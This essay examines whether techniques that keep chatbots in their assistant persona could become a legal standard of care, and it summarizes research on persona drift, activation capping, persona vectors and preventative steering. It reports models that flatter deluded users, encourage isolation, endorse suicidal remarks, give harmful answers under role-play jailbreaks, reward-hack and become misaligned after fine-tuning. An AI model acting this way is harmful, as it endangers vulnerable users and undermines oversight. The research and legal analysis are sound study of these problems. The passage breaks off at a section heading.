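# Could Techniques That Keep an AI Assistant in Character Become a Legal Standard of Care?

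## Legal standards of care and the problem of chatbots leaving their intended character

In tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries, the standard of care is the level of caution legally required of anyone whose activities may hurt others. In a negligence suit, the court measures the defendant's conduct against that standard. Doctors, railroads and car makers have all disputed which precautions it includes, and chatbot developers are now doing the same. Families of users who died by suicide have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, the maker of the role-play app Character.AI, over what the chatbots wrote to those users.

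Developers train chat models to play a particular character, a helpful assistant, but over a long or emotional conversation a model's replies can stop sounding like that character. This fault may bear on such cases, and researchers have built methods to prevent it. Some act on the model's internal activity and others on its training. No court decision or statute found as of December 2026 requires developers to use either kind, but a safety method can matter in court well before any rule requires it.

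### How a model comes to play the Assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages in training a language model. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of books, articles, code and web conversations. Predicting a story well requires some representation of the people in it. In the paper's example, Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and knows. A model trained this way can produce many characters. A persona is the character it is acting as at a given moment, visible in its tone, its claims about itself and its behaviour.

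In post-training, the developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", has the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjusts the model to make helpful and accurate lines more likely and harmful ones less likely. This produces the Assistant persona, the default character that customers meet. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is, but it suggests that a product with one intended character can produce others because the model learned the material for them in pre-training. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available models and concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to its Assistant persona.

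In both stages the developer adjusts the model's weights, billions of stored numbers that stay fixed once training ends. When a user sends a message, the model converts the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, 64 in Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each layer uses its weights to transform the numbers it receives, and the numbers it computes are called activations. The final result determines which word fragment is likely to come next, and the computation then repeats for the fragment after that. Every user of a model gets the same weights, but the activations depend on everything in the conversation so far. Lu and colleagues found a direction in these activations, which they named the Assistant Axis, that tracks how close a model is to the Assistant persona.

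Persona drift is a model's movement away from the Assistant persona during a conversation, without a change to its weights. *ContextEcho* (2026), by Ding, Yu and colleagues, gives a harmless example. In a fresh chat, a coding model answers that it has no preferences. After a long programming session, the same model names Python as its favourite language and gives a reason. The researchers tested 23 models on one such session, comparing each model's answers with those it gave after meaningless filler of the same length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the 23 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drop often appeared at the first measurement, so drift need not be gradual.

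A chatbot that says it likes Python harms nobody, but emotional conversations can do harm. Lu and colleagues describe one in which Qwen at first hedged about its own consciousness, then later assured a simulated user whose family had grown worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

Ding and colleagues define drift by the replies alone and assume nothing about the model's internal state, whereas Lu and colleagues track activations. Courts will mostly see transcripts, which rarely show why a chatbot's manner changed. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a California case from November 2025, the parents of a 23-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his isolation and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to a new model, GPT-4o. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, summarises the complaint. If the new model behaved that way from its first message, the fault lay in the character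 OpenAI had built, and keeping the model close to that character would not have helped.

Persona stabilization refers to methods that keep a model near its intended persona. A developer can train the model further, which changes its weights and so affects every later conversation, or intervene while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. Activation capping takes the second approach by resetting the model's internal activations to a chosen limit whenever they pass it along a given direction. Ding and colleagues instead inserted a short scripted exchange into the conversation that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected style of answer. Nearly every model on which they measured the effect returned to its assistant manner, although their placebo controls suggest a generic reset rather than an effect specific to the reminder.

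Whom a plaintiff can blame for omitting a method depends partly on whether the method changes the model's input or its internals. A company that builds an app on someone else's model can usually insert text into the input, but capping activations requires access to the internals, which is why Lu and colleagues worked with models whose weights are public. They also call using such interventions in production an open challenge.

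### Negligence, strict liability and product defects

A plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. Duty is usually easy to establish for physical harm because, as an analysis in Lawfare explains, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. It is harder to establish for emotional harm, because negligence law imposes a duty to avoid such harm only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. On his reading, a child left severely distressed by a chatbot's sexualised messages would have no negligence claim under existing doctrine. This limit could exclude a good number of cases, since a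 chatbot that drifts from its intended character may well leave a user deluded or distraught but physically unhurt.

According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, breach depends on the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the possible harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. Causation is likely to be the hardest element to prove. In California, the defendant's conduct must have been a substantial factor in bringing about the harm, and Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI to depend on this test. A plaintiff who blames the lack of a persona method has to show that the chatbot's messages contributed to the injury and that the method would have changed those messages. The obvious evidence is a replay of the conversation with the method switched on. Lu and colleagues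 ran such replays but kept the user's messages the same, whereas a real person might have responded differently to the changed replies.

Under strict product liability, a seller is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the seller was. Whether this applies to chatbots is unsettled. Ayanian notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and Ramakrishnan found no state court that had clearly resolved the question. He considers ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing law. In May 2025, however, a federal court allowed key claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which gives product liability theories some support. To hedge, plaintiffs plead both strict liability and negligence, as Zane Shamblin's parents did.

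The law sorts product defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit, such as one cracked bottle from a sound production line. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they would not otherwise appreciate. Persona drift fits a design defect claim more naturally than a manufacturing one. The chatbot does depart from what its maker intended, as a product with a manufacturing defect does, but every user talks to the same weights, and the tendency to drift comes with them. A plaintiff might add a warning claim if the developer knew of the tendency and did not disclose it.

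A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care, which experts may testify, and whether the claim is strong enough to go to trial. The jury, if there is one, decides whether the defendant was careless or the product defective, and whether that caused the harm. Legislatures can add to or replace court-made rules, and agencies can write regulations under powers the legislature gives them.

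Ramakrishnan would shift some decisions from the judge to the jury. When a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a minor to commit suicide, he would let the jury find a breach without further proof of what the developer did wrong. A plaintiff could then reach the jury without identifying a persona method that the developer failed to use. The developer would have more reason than the plaintiff to bring up such methods, to show that it had taken care.

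### Four routes to legal force

A technique can gain legal force as evidence of reasonable care, as a reasonable alternative design, as a statutory duty, or as a term of a settlement or agency order.

Courts could already consider a persona method as evidence of whether a company took reasonable care. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported cases in which courts dealt with technical standards, company policies and industry customs. Compliance was almost never conclusive, and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself. Courts consider custom but aren't bound by it; in the 1932 tugboat case *The T. J. Hooper*, the court was willing to call a whole industry's habits careless. In a trial over a persona method, the plaintiff's expert would testify that researchers had published a workable method before the injury, and the defendant's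 expert would answer that nobody had shown it to work in a large commercial product. The jury could go either way, and its verdict would bind only the parties.

Failing to use a technique can therefore count against a developer even if no law requires it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes the same argument about voluntary AI standards in general: US courts ask what is reasonable rather than merely what is common, so a voluntary framework can still influence their decisions.

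It is unclear how much weight industry custom would carry. Hurwitz and Lu place AI in a "pre-standard" phase and argue that custom gets its authority from accumulated experience, which a young technology lacks in large part. A company's own policies can also help or hurt it in court. A developer that adopts persona stabilization can present it as proof of care, but if it later turns the method off and the risk rises, a plaintiff can use that change as evidence of negligence.

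In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the same chatbot with the technique added would have been safer at acceptable cost, and many courts weigh the design's dangers against its benefits. Feasibility matters more than the developer's diligence. Hurwitz and Lu found that some courts admit standards adopted after an injury solely to show what could have been done, even when those standards do not prove what the industry knew at the time. A laboratory result is some evidence of feasibility, though Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models. The *Shamblin* complaint lists more familiar alternatives: refusing or ending conversations about self-harm, escalating crises, and using guardrails that the plaintiffs say were effective elsewhere.

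A statute can make using a technique a legal duty. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, violating a safety statute can itself establish breach if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred. The doctrine works best with specific commands, such as a law requiring headlights at night. Violating a general order to keep a workplace safe tends to serve only as evidence of negligence. Similarly, if a law required activation capping by name, plaintiffs could easily show breach when a developer didn't use it, but if it required "reasonable measures" against harmful drift, they would still need expert testimony about what was reasonable. A developer that meets every statutory requirement can still be liable for negligence unless the legislature has expressly granted protection.

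California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a social or romantic relationship. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, both states require operators to disclose that the user is not talking to a human and to maintain protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires break reminders for minors and, from July 2027, annual reports. None of these requirements specifies how a developer should train a model's persona or constrain its activations.

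Settlements can go further than statutes because the parties may agree to terms that no legislature has considered. When state attorneys general settle with a company, they can ask a judge to enter the terms as a consent judgment, which the court can enforce. The judge does not decide what care the law requires of everyone else. In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over claims that its social media platforms were addictive and harmful to children. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) states that the test for approval was whether the judgment was "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with law and public policy. Meta maintained that it had acted reasonably and lawfully at all times.

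Whitford and Miller (2026) reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* that chatbot developers will likely face similar pressure. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs, problems closely related to persona, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). An agency order could similarly require the company it names to use a particular technique.

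Private settlements are harder to examine. Character Technologies and its co-defendants settled *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, and Hurwitz and Lu describe the terms as undisclosed. The terms could include a promise about how the company trains or constrains its models, but that promise would not bind other developers.

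## Activation capping: what the Assistant Axis experiments showed

Whichever legal route a plaintiff takes, activation capping matters only if someone can show that it works. Most of the public evidence comes from a January 2026 paper by Lu and colleagues, later accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML. The paper reports several experiments on different kinds of conversation, and a lawyer could easily cite the number from one experiment as if it applied to the harm described in another.

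### How the researchers found the axis

Lu and colleagues first needed to know what a model's activations look like when it plays a character other than the Assistant. They used another language model to help draw up 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester, oracle and ghost, and five prompts for each that tell a model to play it. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would likely answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Pairing every prompt with every question produced 1,200 answers per role. For comparison, they collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model in its default state, with either no instructions or a plain one such as "Respond as yourself". They ran this on Google's Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

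A grading model checked whether each answer took on its role, and the researchers discarded the ones that did not. For each role, they then averaged the activations behind the remaining answers to get a list of thousands of numbers, which they call a role vector. They got the same kind of list for the Assistant from the default answers.

Lu and colleagues computed the Assistant Axis by taking the average activations for the default Assistant and subtracting the mean of the role vectors, which came only from answers in which the model fully played the part. Adding a small amount of this axis to a model's activations moves them away from the average role and towards the Assistant. To measure how Assistant-like a response is, one multiplies each number in its activations by the matching number in the axis and adds up the products. This total, called the projection, is high for responses near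 the Assistant and low for those far from it.

A subtraction like this always yields some direction, so the researchers checked whether theirs was meaningful. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, this direction was close to the Assistant Axis, with reviewers and analysts towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The researchers also pushed models along the axis. When they pushed Qwen away from the Assistant end, it generated a fictional human biography for itself, including a birthplace and years of professional experience.

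Still, the axis captures only part of what a persona is. On ordinary chat responses, all the persona directions together explained 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and Lu and colleagues call the assumption that the Assistant corresponds to a single straight direction "likely flawed". *Many Are My Names* (2026), which breaks activations into much finer features, also gives a reason to doubt that assumption. One feature tied to the model's identity as a language model was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples across four other characters, so the Assistant shares some of its features with the personas it is supposed to differ from.

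### When models drift, and whether drift leads to harm

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track a model's position through conversations in four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. For each domain, they wrote five user profiles and generated 20 topics per profile, then had another language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. They repeated the study with three different models as the user, and people read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural.

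The three models mostly stayed close to the Assistant in coding and writing conversations, though Gemma drifted somewhat in writing. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three moved well away from it, whichever model played the user.

The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that response had moved from the previous one. A model's position therefore depends heavily on what the user has just written, and a distressed user tends to keep writing distressed messages. This pattern differs from the slow slide that the word "drift" suggests. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept models near the Assistant.

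Other studies complicate the division between safe and risky topics. Most of the models that Ding and colleagues tested lost their assistant manner after a long programming session. That session ran to 1,242 turns, compared with at most 15 in the Assistant Axis experiments, so both results can be right. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) studied real users, older adults talking to a voice assistant. Drift appeared in 160 of 449 sessions and usually peaked in the later middle of the conversation. Sessions on physical wellness drifted most, ahead of the mental health check-ins. The study counted departures from the assigned role as drift, for instance when the assistant overstepped its boundaries, and did not measure activations.

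Lu and colleagues tested whether a model gives harmful answers more often when it leaves the Assistant persona, which is not harmful in itself. They opened 2,750 short exchanges by telling the model to play one of the 275 roles and asking it an innocent question. They recorded where its response fell on the axis, then followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the second message harmfully. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the model gave harmful answers.

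Harmfulness also depended partly on which character the model played. An angel and a demon were about the same distance from the Assistant, but the demon gave far more harmful answers. Responses at the Assistant end of the axis were very rarely harmful.

This experiment makes it plausible that persona drift raises the risk of chatbots harming vulnerable people, but it doesn't show by how much. A complaint that cited it as proof that drift causes such harm would overstate the result. The exchanges lasted two turns, the researchers deliberately put the model into character, and the second message was an openly harmful request. These conditions don't resemble a lonely person talking to a chatbot for months.

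### The capping rule

Activation capping stops the projection from falling below a chosen limit. In the rule that Lu and colleagues use, h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h,v⟩ for the projection of h onto v, and τ for the limit:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

The arrow means the result on the right replaces h. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let v be (0.6, 0.8) and τ be 3.

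Suppose first that h is (1, 2). The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 0.8 below the limit. The smaller of −0.8 and 0 is −0.8, and subtracting −0.8 times v adds (0.48, 0.64) to h. The new activations are (1.48, 2.64), and their projection is 3, the limit.

Now suppose h is (3, 2). The projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4, which is above the limit. The smaller of 0.4 and 0 is 0, so the rule subtracts nothing from h.

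Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum value for activations along the axis. It changes activations only in that direction, so it doesn't alter information at right angles to the axis. The model's later layers then use the adjusted activations.

The rule leaves the limit and the layers open, so the researchers found both by trial. They measured projections across 912,000 samples of the models answering as themselves or in other roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as limits. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving ability. Capping one layer did too little, so they tried blocks of neighbouring layers and settled on layers 46 to 53 in Qwen and 56 to 71 in Llama, which are middle to late layers in each model.

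Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, describes capping as a "light-touch" intervention that leaves most behaviour alone. The cap may act more often than that suggests. According to the paper, the 25th percentile, which is used as the limit, lies close to the average projection of an ordinary Assistant response. If so, a fair number of ordinary responses must fall a little below the limit, and the cap will adjust those too. The researchers also tested whether the adjustment does any damage.

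### The 60% reduction

The main test used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that the three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when sent such prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when sent the harmful questions alone. They then ran 1,100 of the prompts through Qwen and Llama with capping on, but did not report a capping test for Gemma.

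Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Anthropic's summary of the same work gives "roughly 50%", and a careful expert witness would want to know why the figures differ. The reduction is relative, so a high starting rate leaves many harmful answers. A 60% cut would leave about 26 per 100 prompts from a starting rate of 65.3%, and about 35 from 88.5%.

To test whether capping reduced the models' abilities, the researchers ran the capped models on four benchmarks: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on school mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. They included the last because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. Capping largely preserved performance, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

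This is a good result, and the most useful one in the paper for a plaintiff who has to propose a reasonable alternative design, because it covers both safety and cost. A defence expert could fairly object that Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings by its scores on these same tests, so its results probably look a little better than they would on new material. The larger objection is that the 60% applies to people who were trying to make the model misbehave. Nobody has measured how much capping reduces harmful replies to distressed users, so a lawyer who told a jury that it prevents 60% of them would be misusing the number.

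### Replays of conversations with distressed users

The evidence on distress consists of individual conversations in which a researcher or a language model played the user. After the model being tested drifted, Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with the cap on.

In one of the replayed conversations, a user whose family was worried had come to believe that they were discovering a new theory of AI consciousness. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. As its projection onto the Assistant Axis fell, it praised the user and dismissed the family's concern. In the replay with activation capping, Qwen discussed consciousness in a more measured way and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

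In another conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a trauma they were afraid to share with anyone. The uncapped model encouraged them to withdraw, offered permanent companionship when the user said they would never speak to anyone else again, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The capped model still offered comfort but steered the user towards other people.

The third conversation most closely resembles the allegations in the lawsuits. A simulated user grew attached to Llama. The model's first replies were cautious, but according to Anthropic it gradually took on the role of a romantic companion. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea and failed to recognise an emergency. The capped model suggested contact with other people and identified the user's suicidal thoughts as signs of serious distress.

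These replays help a plaintiff more than the jailbreak figure in one respect, because they show the relevant kind of harm in the relevant kind of conversation. They also show that the cap can change a model's replies without making it refuse to talk. But a handful of chosen examples cannot establish a success rate. Lu and colleagues leave open what the best response to a person at risk would be, and they do not claim that the capped replies provide it. A plaintiff could truthfully say that capping removed harmful replies from published examples that resemble the case, but claiming that it would have saved a particular person goes well beyond what the researchers tested.

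Turning such examples into a rate will be difficult, because someone has to score the replies. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark for crisis support, originally included a drift rating for each chatbot message. Its raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and its developers withdrew the measure.

### Newer models and other languages

The study included no frontier models, the most capable ones available, and none with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each word fragment. Only Qwen was trained in step-by-step reasoning, and Lu and colleagues turned off its "thinking" mode. Commercial chatbots often have one or more of these features. Lu and colleagues chose models with public weights because they needed them for the experiments, so we can infer little from the omissions about whether capping would fail elsewhere. A large developer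 has access to the internals of its own models and can run the test itself, and a plaintiff's lawyer would surely ask whether it had.

A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026), applied the capping operation to Qwen3.5-27B, a newer model, while it reasoned through long programming tasks. The capped direction was linked to reward hacking, or gaming a test instead of solving the problem. Reward hacking fell significantly, without a comparable loss of ability. This is evidence that capping can work on a reasoning model, but it leaves the Assistant Axis untested on such models.

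*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) is the closest to a replication. Working mainly with Qwen 3 32B, Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the axis in English from only 30 roles and 50 questions. It nearly matched the published axis, with a similarity of 0.964, where 1 means the same direction. They also steered the model towards the Assistant end in nine languages, and the rate of harmful help on jailbreak prompts fell from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering shifts activations by a set amount whether or not they have passed a limit, so this result supports the axis more directly than it supports the cap.

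The same study found that a cap set on English data would alter the model's normal behaviour in other languages, which is a problem for a company with customers around the world. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis separately in 30 other languages, and its similarity to the English one ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. They then compared the model's default state in each language with the English limit. The default state lies above the limit in English, where the cap leaves it alone, but below it in all 30 other languages, where the cap would change it. The change would be largest in languages with little text on the web. They measured positions and did not run the cap, so it is unclear whether a Swahili speaker would receive worse answers, safer ones or both.

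A developer therefore can't copy the published settings and expect the published results. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reached a similar conclusion about ordinary steering after testing four models and seven behaviours. Of the chosen settings that steered at all, 37.5% held up on new data when Raj allowed a loss of one percentage point in general ability, and 72.7% did when he allowed three. The usable range depended on the model, the behaviour, the direction and the layer. A legal rule that only required "activation capping" would leave all of those choices to the developer, who could comply even with a badly chosen limit that protected nobody.

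### Side effects and criticism

The four benchmarks could miss much of what users value, and research on steering in general suggests checking more widely for side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) examined pairs of behaviours in three models and found that steering one significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of pairs. The typical change was modest, 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. A cap intervenes less often than constant steering, so it may cause fewer side effects, but that is a guess until someone runs the same test on it.

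Side effects would matter most in emotional support, since the conversations that trigger the cap are often those where people want warmth. The only direct evidence is that capped models did about as well as before on the 171 emotional-intelligence problems. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) studied three components of empathy in models' activations and found that they are partly entangled, so an intervention aimed at one quality might disturb a related one.

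Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) found in *INTIMA*, a benchmark of companionship behaviour, that models keep fewer boundaries as users become more vulnerable, which fits the drift results. They also found that OpenAI's GPT5-mini kept firmer boundaries than the earlier o4-mini, and that users noticed the change and complained it was "colder". In a risk-utility argument, a defendant would count that coldness as a drawback of the safer design.

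Role-play has had even less testing. None of the four benchmarks covers fiction or character work. In the paper's one replay of a jailbreak, capped Qwen still took on the assigned role and either declined the unethical requests or suggested legitimate alternatives, which is about what a developer would want. But Anthropic reports that steering towards the Assistant end makes models more resistant to role-play prompts in general. That may be a small loss for a general assistant, but a company that sells conversations with fictional characters would lose part of its product.

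People who keep long-term relationships with AI characters raised this objection soon after the paper appeared. *Coherence, Not Conformity* (2026), a blog post from that community, points out that the researchers never tested Anthropic's own model, Claude. It mainly objects that the same cap applies to a user who is becoming delusional and to one who has deliberately built a character over months. It proposes a looser limit for established users who show no signs of harm, and a tighter one when signs of isolation or vulnerability appear.

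The post also quotes replies on X from Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors. Lindsey described the Llama conversation as "shallow sycophancy / playing into a hype spiral" and suggested that Claude has a richer default persona than the models in the study. Lindsey seems plainly right about the transcript. Neither reply addresses the complaint about uniformity, but the proposed remedy would require the developer to judge from the conversation which users are vulnerable, and a user who had seemed stable for months would have the loosest limit when a crisis began.

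### Use in commercial products

As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to cap a commercial chatbot along the Assistant Axis. Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public research demonstration, lets visitors compare replies from an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and a capped one. The demonstration would make an effective courtroom exhibit, but it covers only one open model and does not establish that the method is ready for a product with millions of users.

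Capping takes little computation, since each capped layer needs one projection and at most one small addition per word fragment. Building it into the software that runs models quickly may be harder. In a side experiment that capped a closely related direction, Lu and colleagues switched to a faster program for running models and found that scores were consistently 2% to 3% worse than with the slower one. They expected the slower program would have recovered some of the loss.

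Meek and colleagues note that production systems have already used simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect misuse such as cybercrime. A plaintiff could cite this to show that developers can access activations at commercial scale. The developer could answer that a classifier only reads the activations, so its mistakes don't change the reply, while a badly set cap does.

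## Training-based methods: persona vectors, character training and corrective fine-tuning

Activation capping has to run in every conversation. A developer can instead change the model's weights before anyone talks to it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A plaintiff who proposes better training as the reasonable alternative design is asking developers to improve something they all already do. But researchers built most training-based methods to address changes in a model's character that happen during training, not persona drift.

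Different methods are available to different companies. A developer builds the model, a fine-tuner trains it further for its own purposes, and a deployer puts it in front of users. One company may do all three, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

### How to find a persona vector

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that each correspond to one character trait. They studied traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (stating invented things as fact) in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

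Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the recipe. To find the vector for evil, they take 20 questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. They put each one to the model under five differently worded instructions to be evil, and again under instructions to be harmless. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the answers that pass on both. They then average the activations behind each group and subtract:

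v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Here h₊ stands for the activations at one layer behind the evil answers, and h₋ for those behind the harmless ones.

The same researchers extracted vectors at successive points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could still steer the finished model. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which pre-training supplies the characters and post-training selects among them. The finding would also help an expert defend the measurement in court, since the vectors are evidently not an accident of one version of the model.

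*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) studied 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen describe how a clinician might behave. Several of these, including excessive validation, premature reassurance and over-intimacy, are subtler than evil and much closer to what the chatbot complaints allege. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 were desirable, and the models' default behaviour matched that judgement on 16, though steering could still bring out the undesirable styles.

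Extraction does not always work. When Zeng and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to be evil, it refused to write the examples, so they had to use a vector from a fine-tuned variant. They also say a full search over layers and strengths takes around 10 hours per trait on one graphics processor. That is trivial for a large company, but it adds up over dozens of traits and frequent model updates.

### Screening the training data

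Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to screen data before training starts. A developer runs candidate training examples through the model, projects the activations onto a persona vector, and looks for datasets with unusually high scores. The team had found that the further fine-tuning moved a model along a vector, the more strongly the model showed the corresponding trait, so a high score should predict that training on the dataset will strengthen that trait.

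Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that this screen can fail to separate more harmful training data from less harmful data. They taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 recent facts, using one kind of dataset that told the model to assert the false version and another that described a world in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the first kind led to more harmful or malicious answers on unrelated questions than the second did. The persona vectors detected the falsehoods, which ordinary content filters almost entirely missed, but gave both kinds of dataset similar scores. The screen could therefore alert a developer to a problem in its data without showing how much damage to expect.

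In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) screened preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers from which a model learns what people like. Their method lists the concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. They found that Dolci, a commonly used open dataset, made models more sycophantic and easier to jailbreak, even though nobody had tampered with it. A plaintiff in a sycophancy case could use this finding to argue that ordinary preference data carries a known risk and that a developer can check for it in advance.

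Bhalla and colleagues then planted traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in 5% of the training data for Llama-3.1-8B and tried four remedies. They filtered the data, steered the activations during training, subtracted the trait from the reward, or added a prompt during training that asked for the trait. All four reduced the traits, but filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits, which have no particular words to remove.

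### Preventative steering

A developer that wants to keep suspect data can try to block the trait while training on it. Preventative steering adds the persona vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning:

h ← h + α·v

The number α sets the strength of the vector. Adding a bad trait during training is meant to keep the model from learning it. Suppose the training examples contain flattering answers. Training would normally adjust the weights until flattery became likely. With the sycophancy vector added, flattery is already likely, so training adjusts the weights less. When training ends, the developer removes the vector and, with it, the flattery it supplied.

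Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this independently in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine or security, then asked it open questions on other subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on the bad legal advice, a grading model judged 25.3% of the answers misaligned. When the researchers switched on an evil vector during training, it judged 1% misaligned. Across the four subjects, this method reduced misaligned answers by an average of 96.6% and also made incoherent answers rarer. Extracting the vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

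Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that score well. Without steering, this training raised a small Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added, the score stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at high strength. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning could fairly call preventative steering infeasible at that stage.

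It would have more trouble dismissing another method in the same study, which mixes ordinary helpful examples into the training data. When Kaczér and colleagues selected those examples carefully, adding 5% to the training data reduced misalignment by 94.3%. A simpler version of the method did not hinder reinforcement learning at all.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, measured the method's effect on a model's knowledge. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model at run time reduced hallucination by the same amount but left accuracy at 37% and damaged general knowledge. The comparison favours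 steering during training over constant steering at run time, though not necessarily over a cap.

Knowledge scores can miss other changes. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether three steered models still refused harmful requests. Steering against hallucination unintentionally made them much safer. On one standard test, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, though much of this drop may only have undone damage that the hallucination data had caused.

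The results for sycophancy, the trait that matters more in the lawsuits, were less encouraging. The rate of harmful answers on the same test rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, and on a different test Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%. Much of the sycophancy also remained. Models that scored 89% or more for the trait after fine-tuning on deliberately sycophantic data still scored between 27.9% and 76.4% at the greatest strength. These results come from single runs on extreme data. With ordinary medical data, Chen and Arditi found that preventative steering reduced sycophancy to about zero with hardly any loss of general knowledge. A developer would still be unwise to adopt the method without testing refusals too, and a defence expert would cite the Llama result.

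Preventative steering requires control of both the training and the model's activations. A developer has both, and so does a fine-tuner working with public weights. A fine-tuner that trains a model through a developer's online service depends on the developer to enable the method, which is the arrangement Kaczér and colleagues had in mind. A company that only deploys the model can't use this method.

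The method leaves a training log of the vector, layer and strength used, and any scores from screening the data. If a developer saw a high sycophancy score and trained on the data anyway, the log would be damaging evidence.

### Character training

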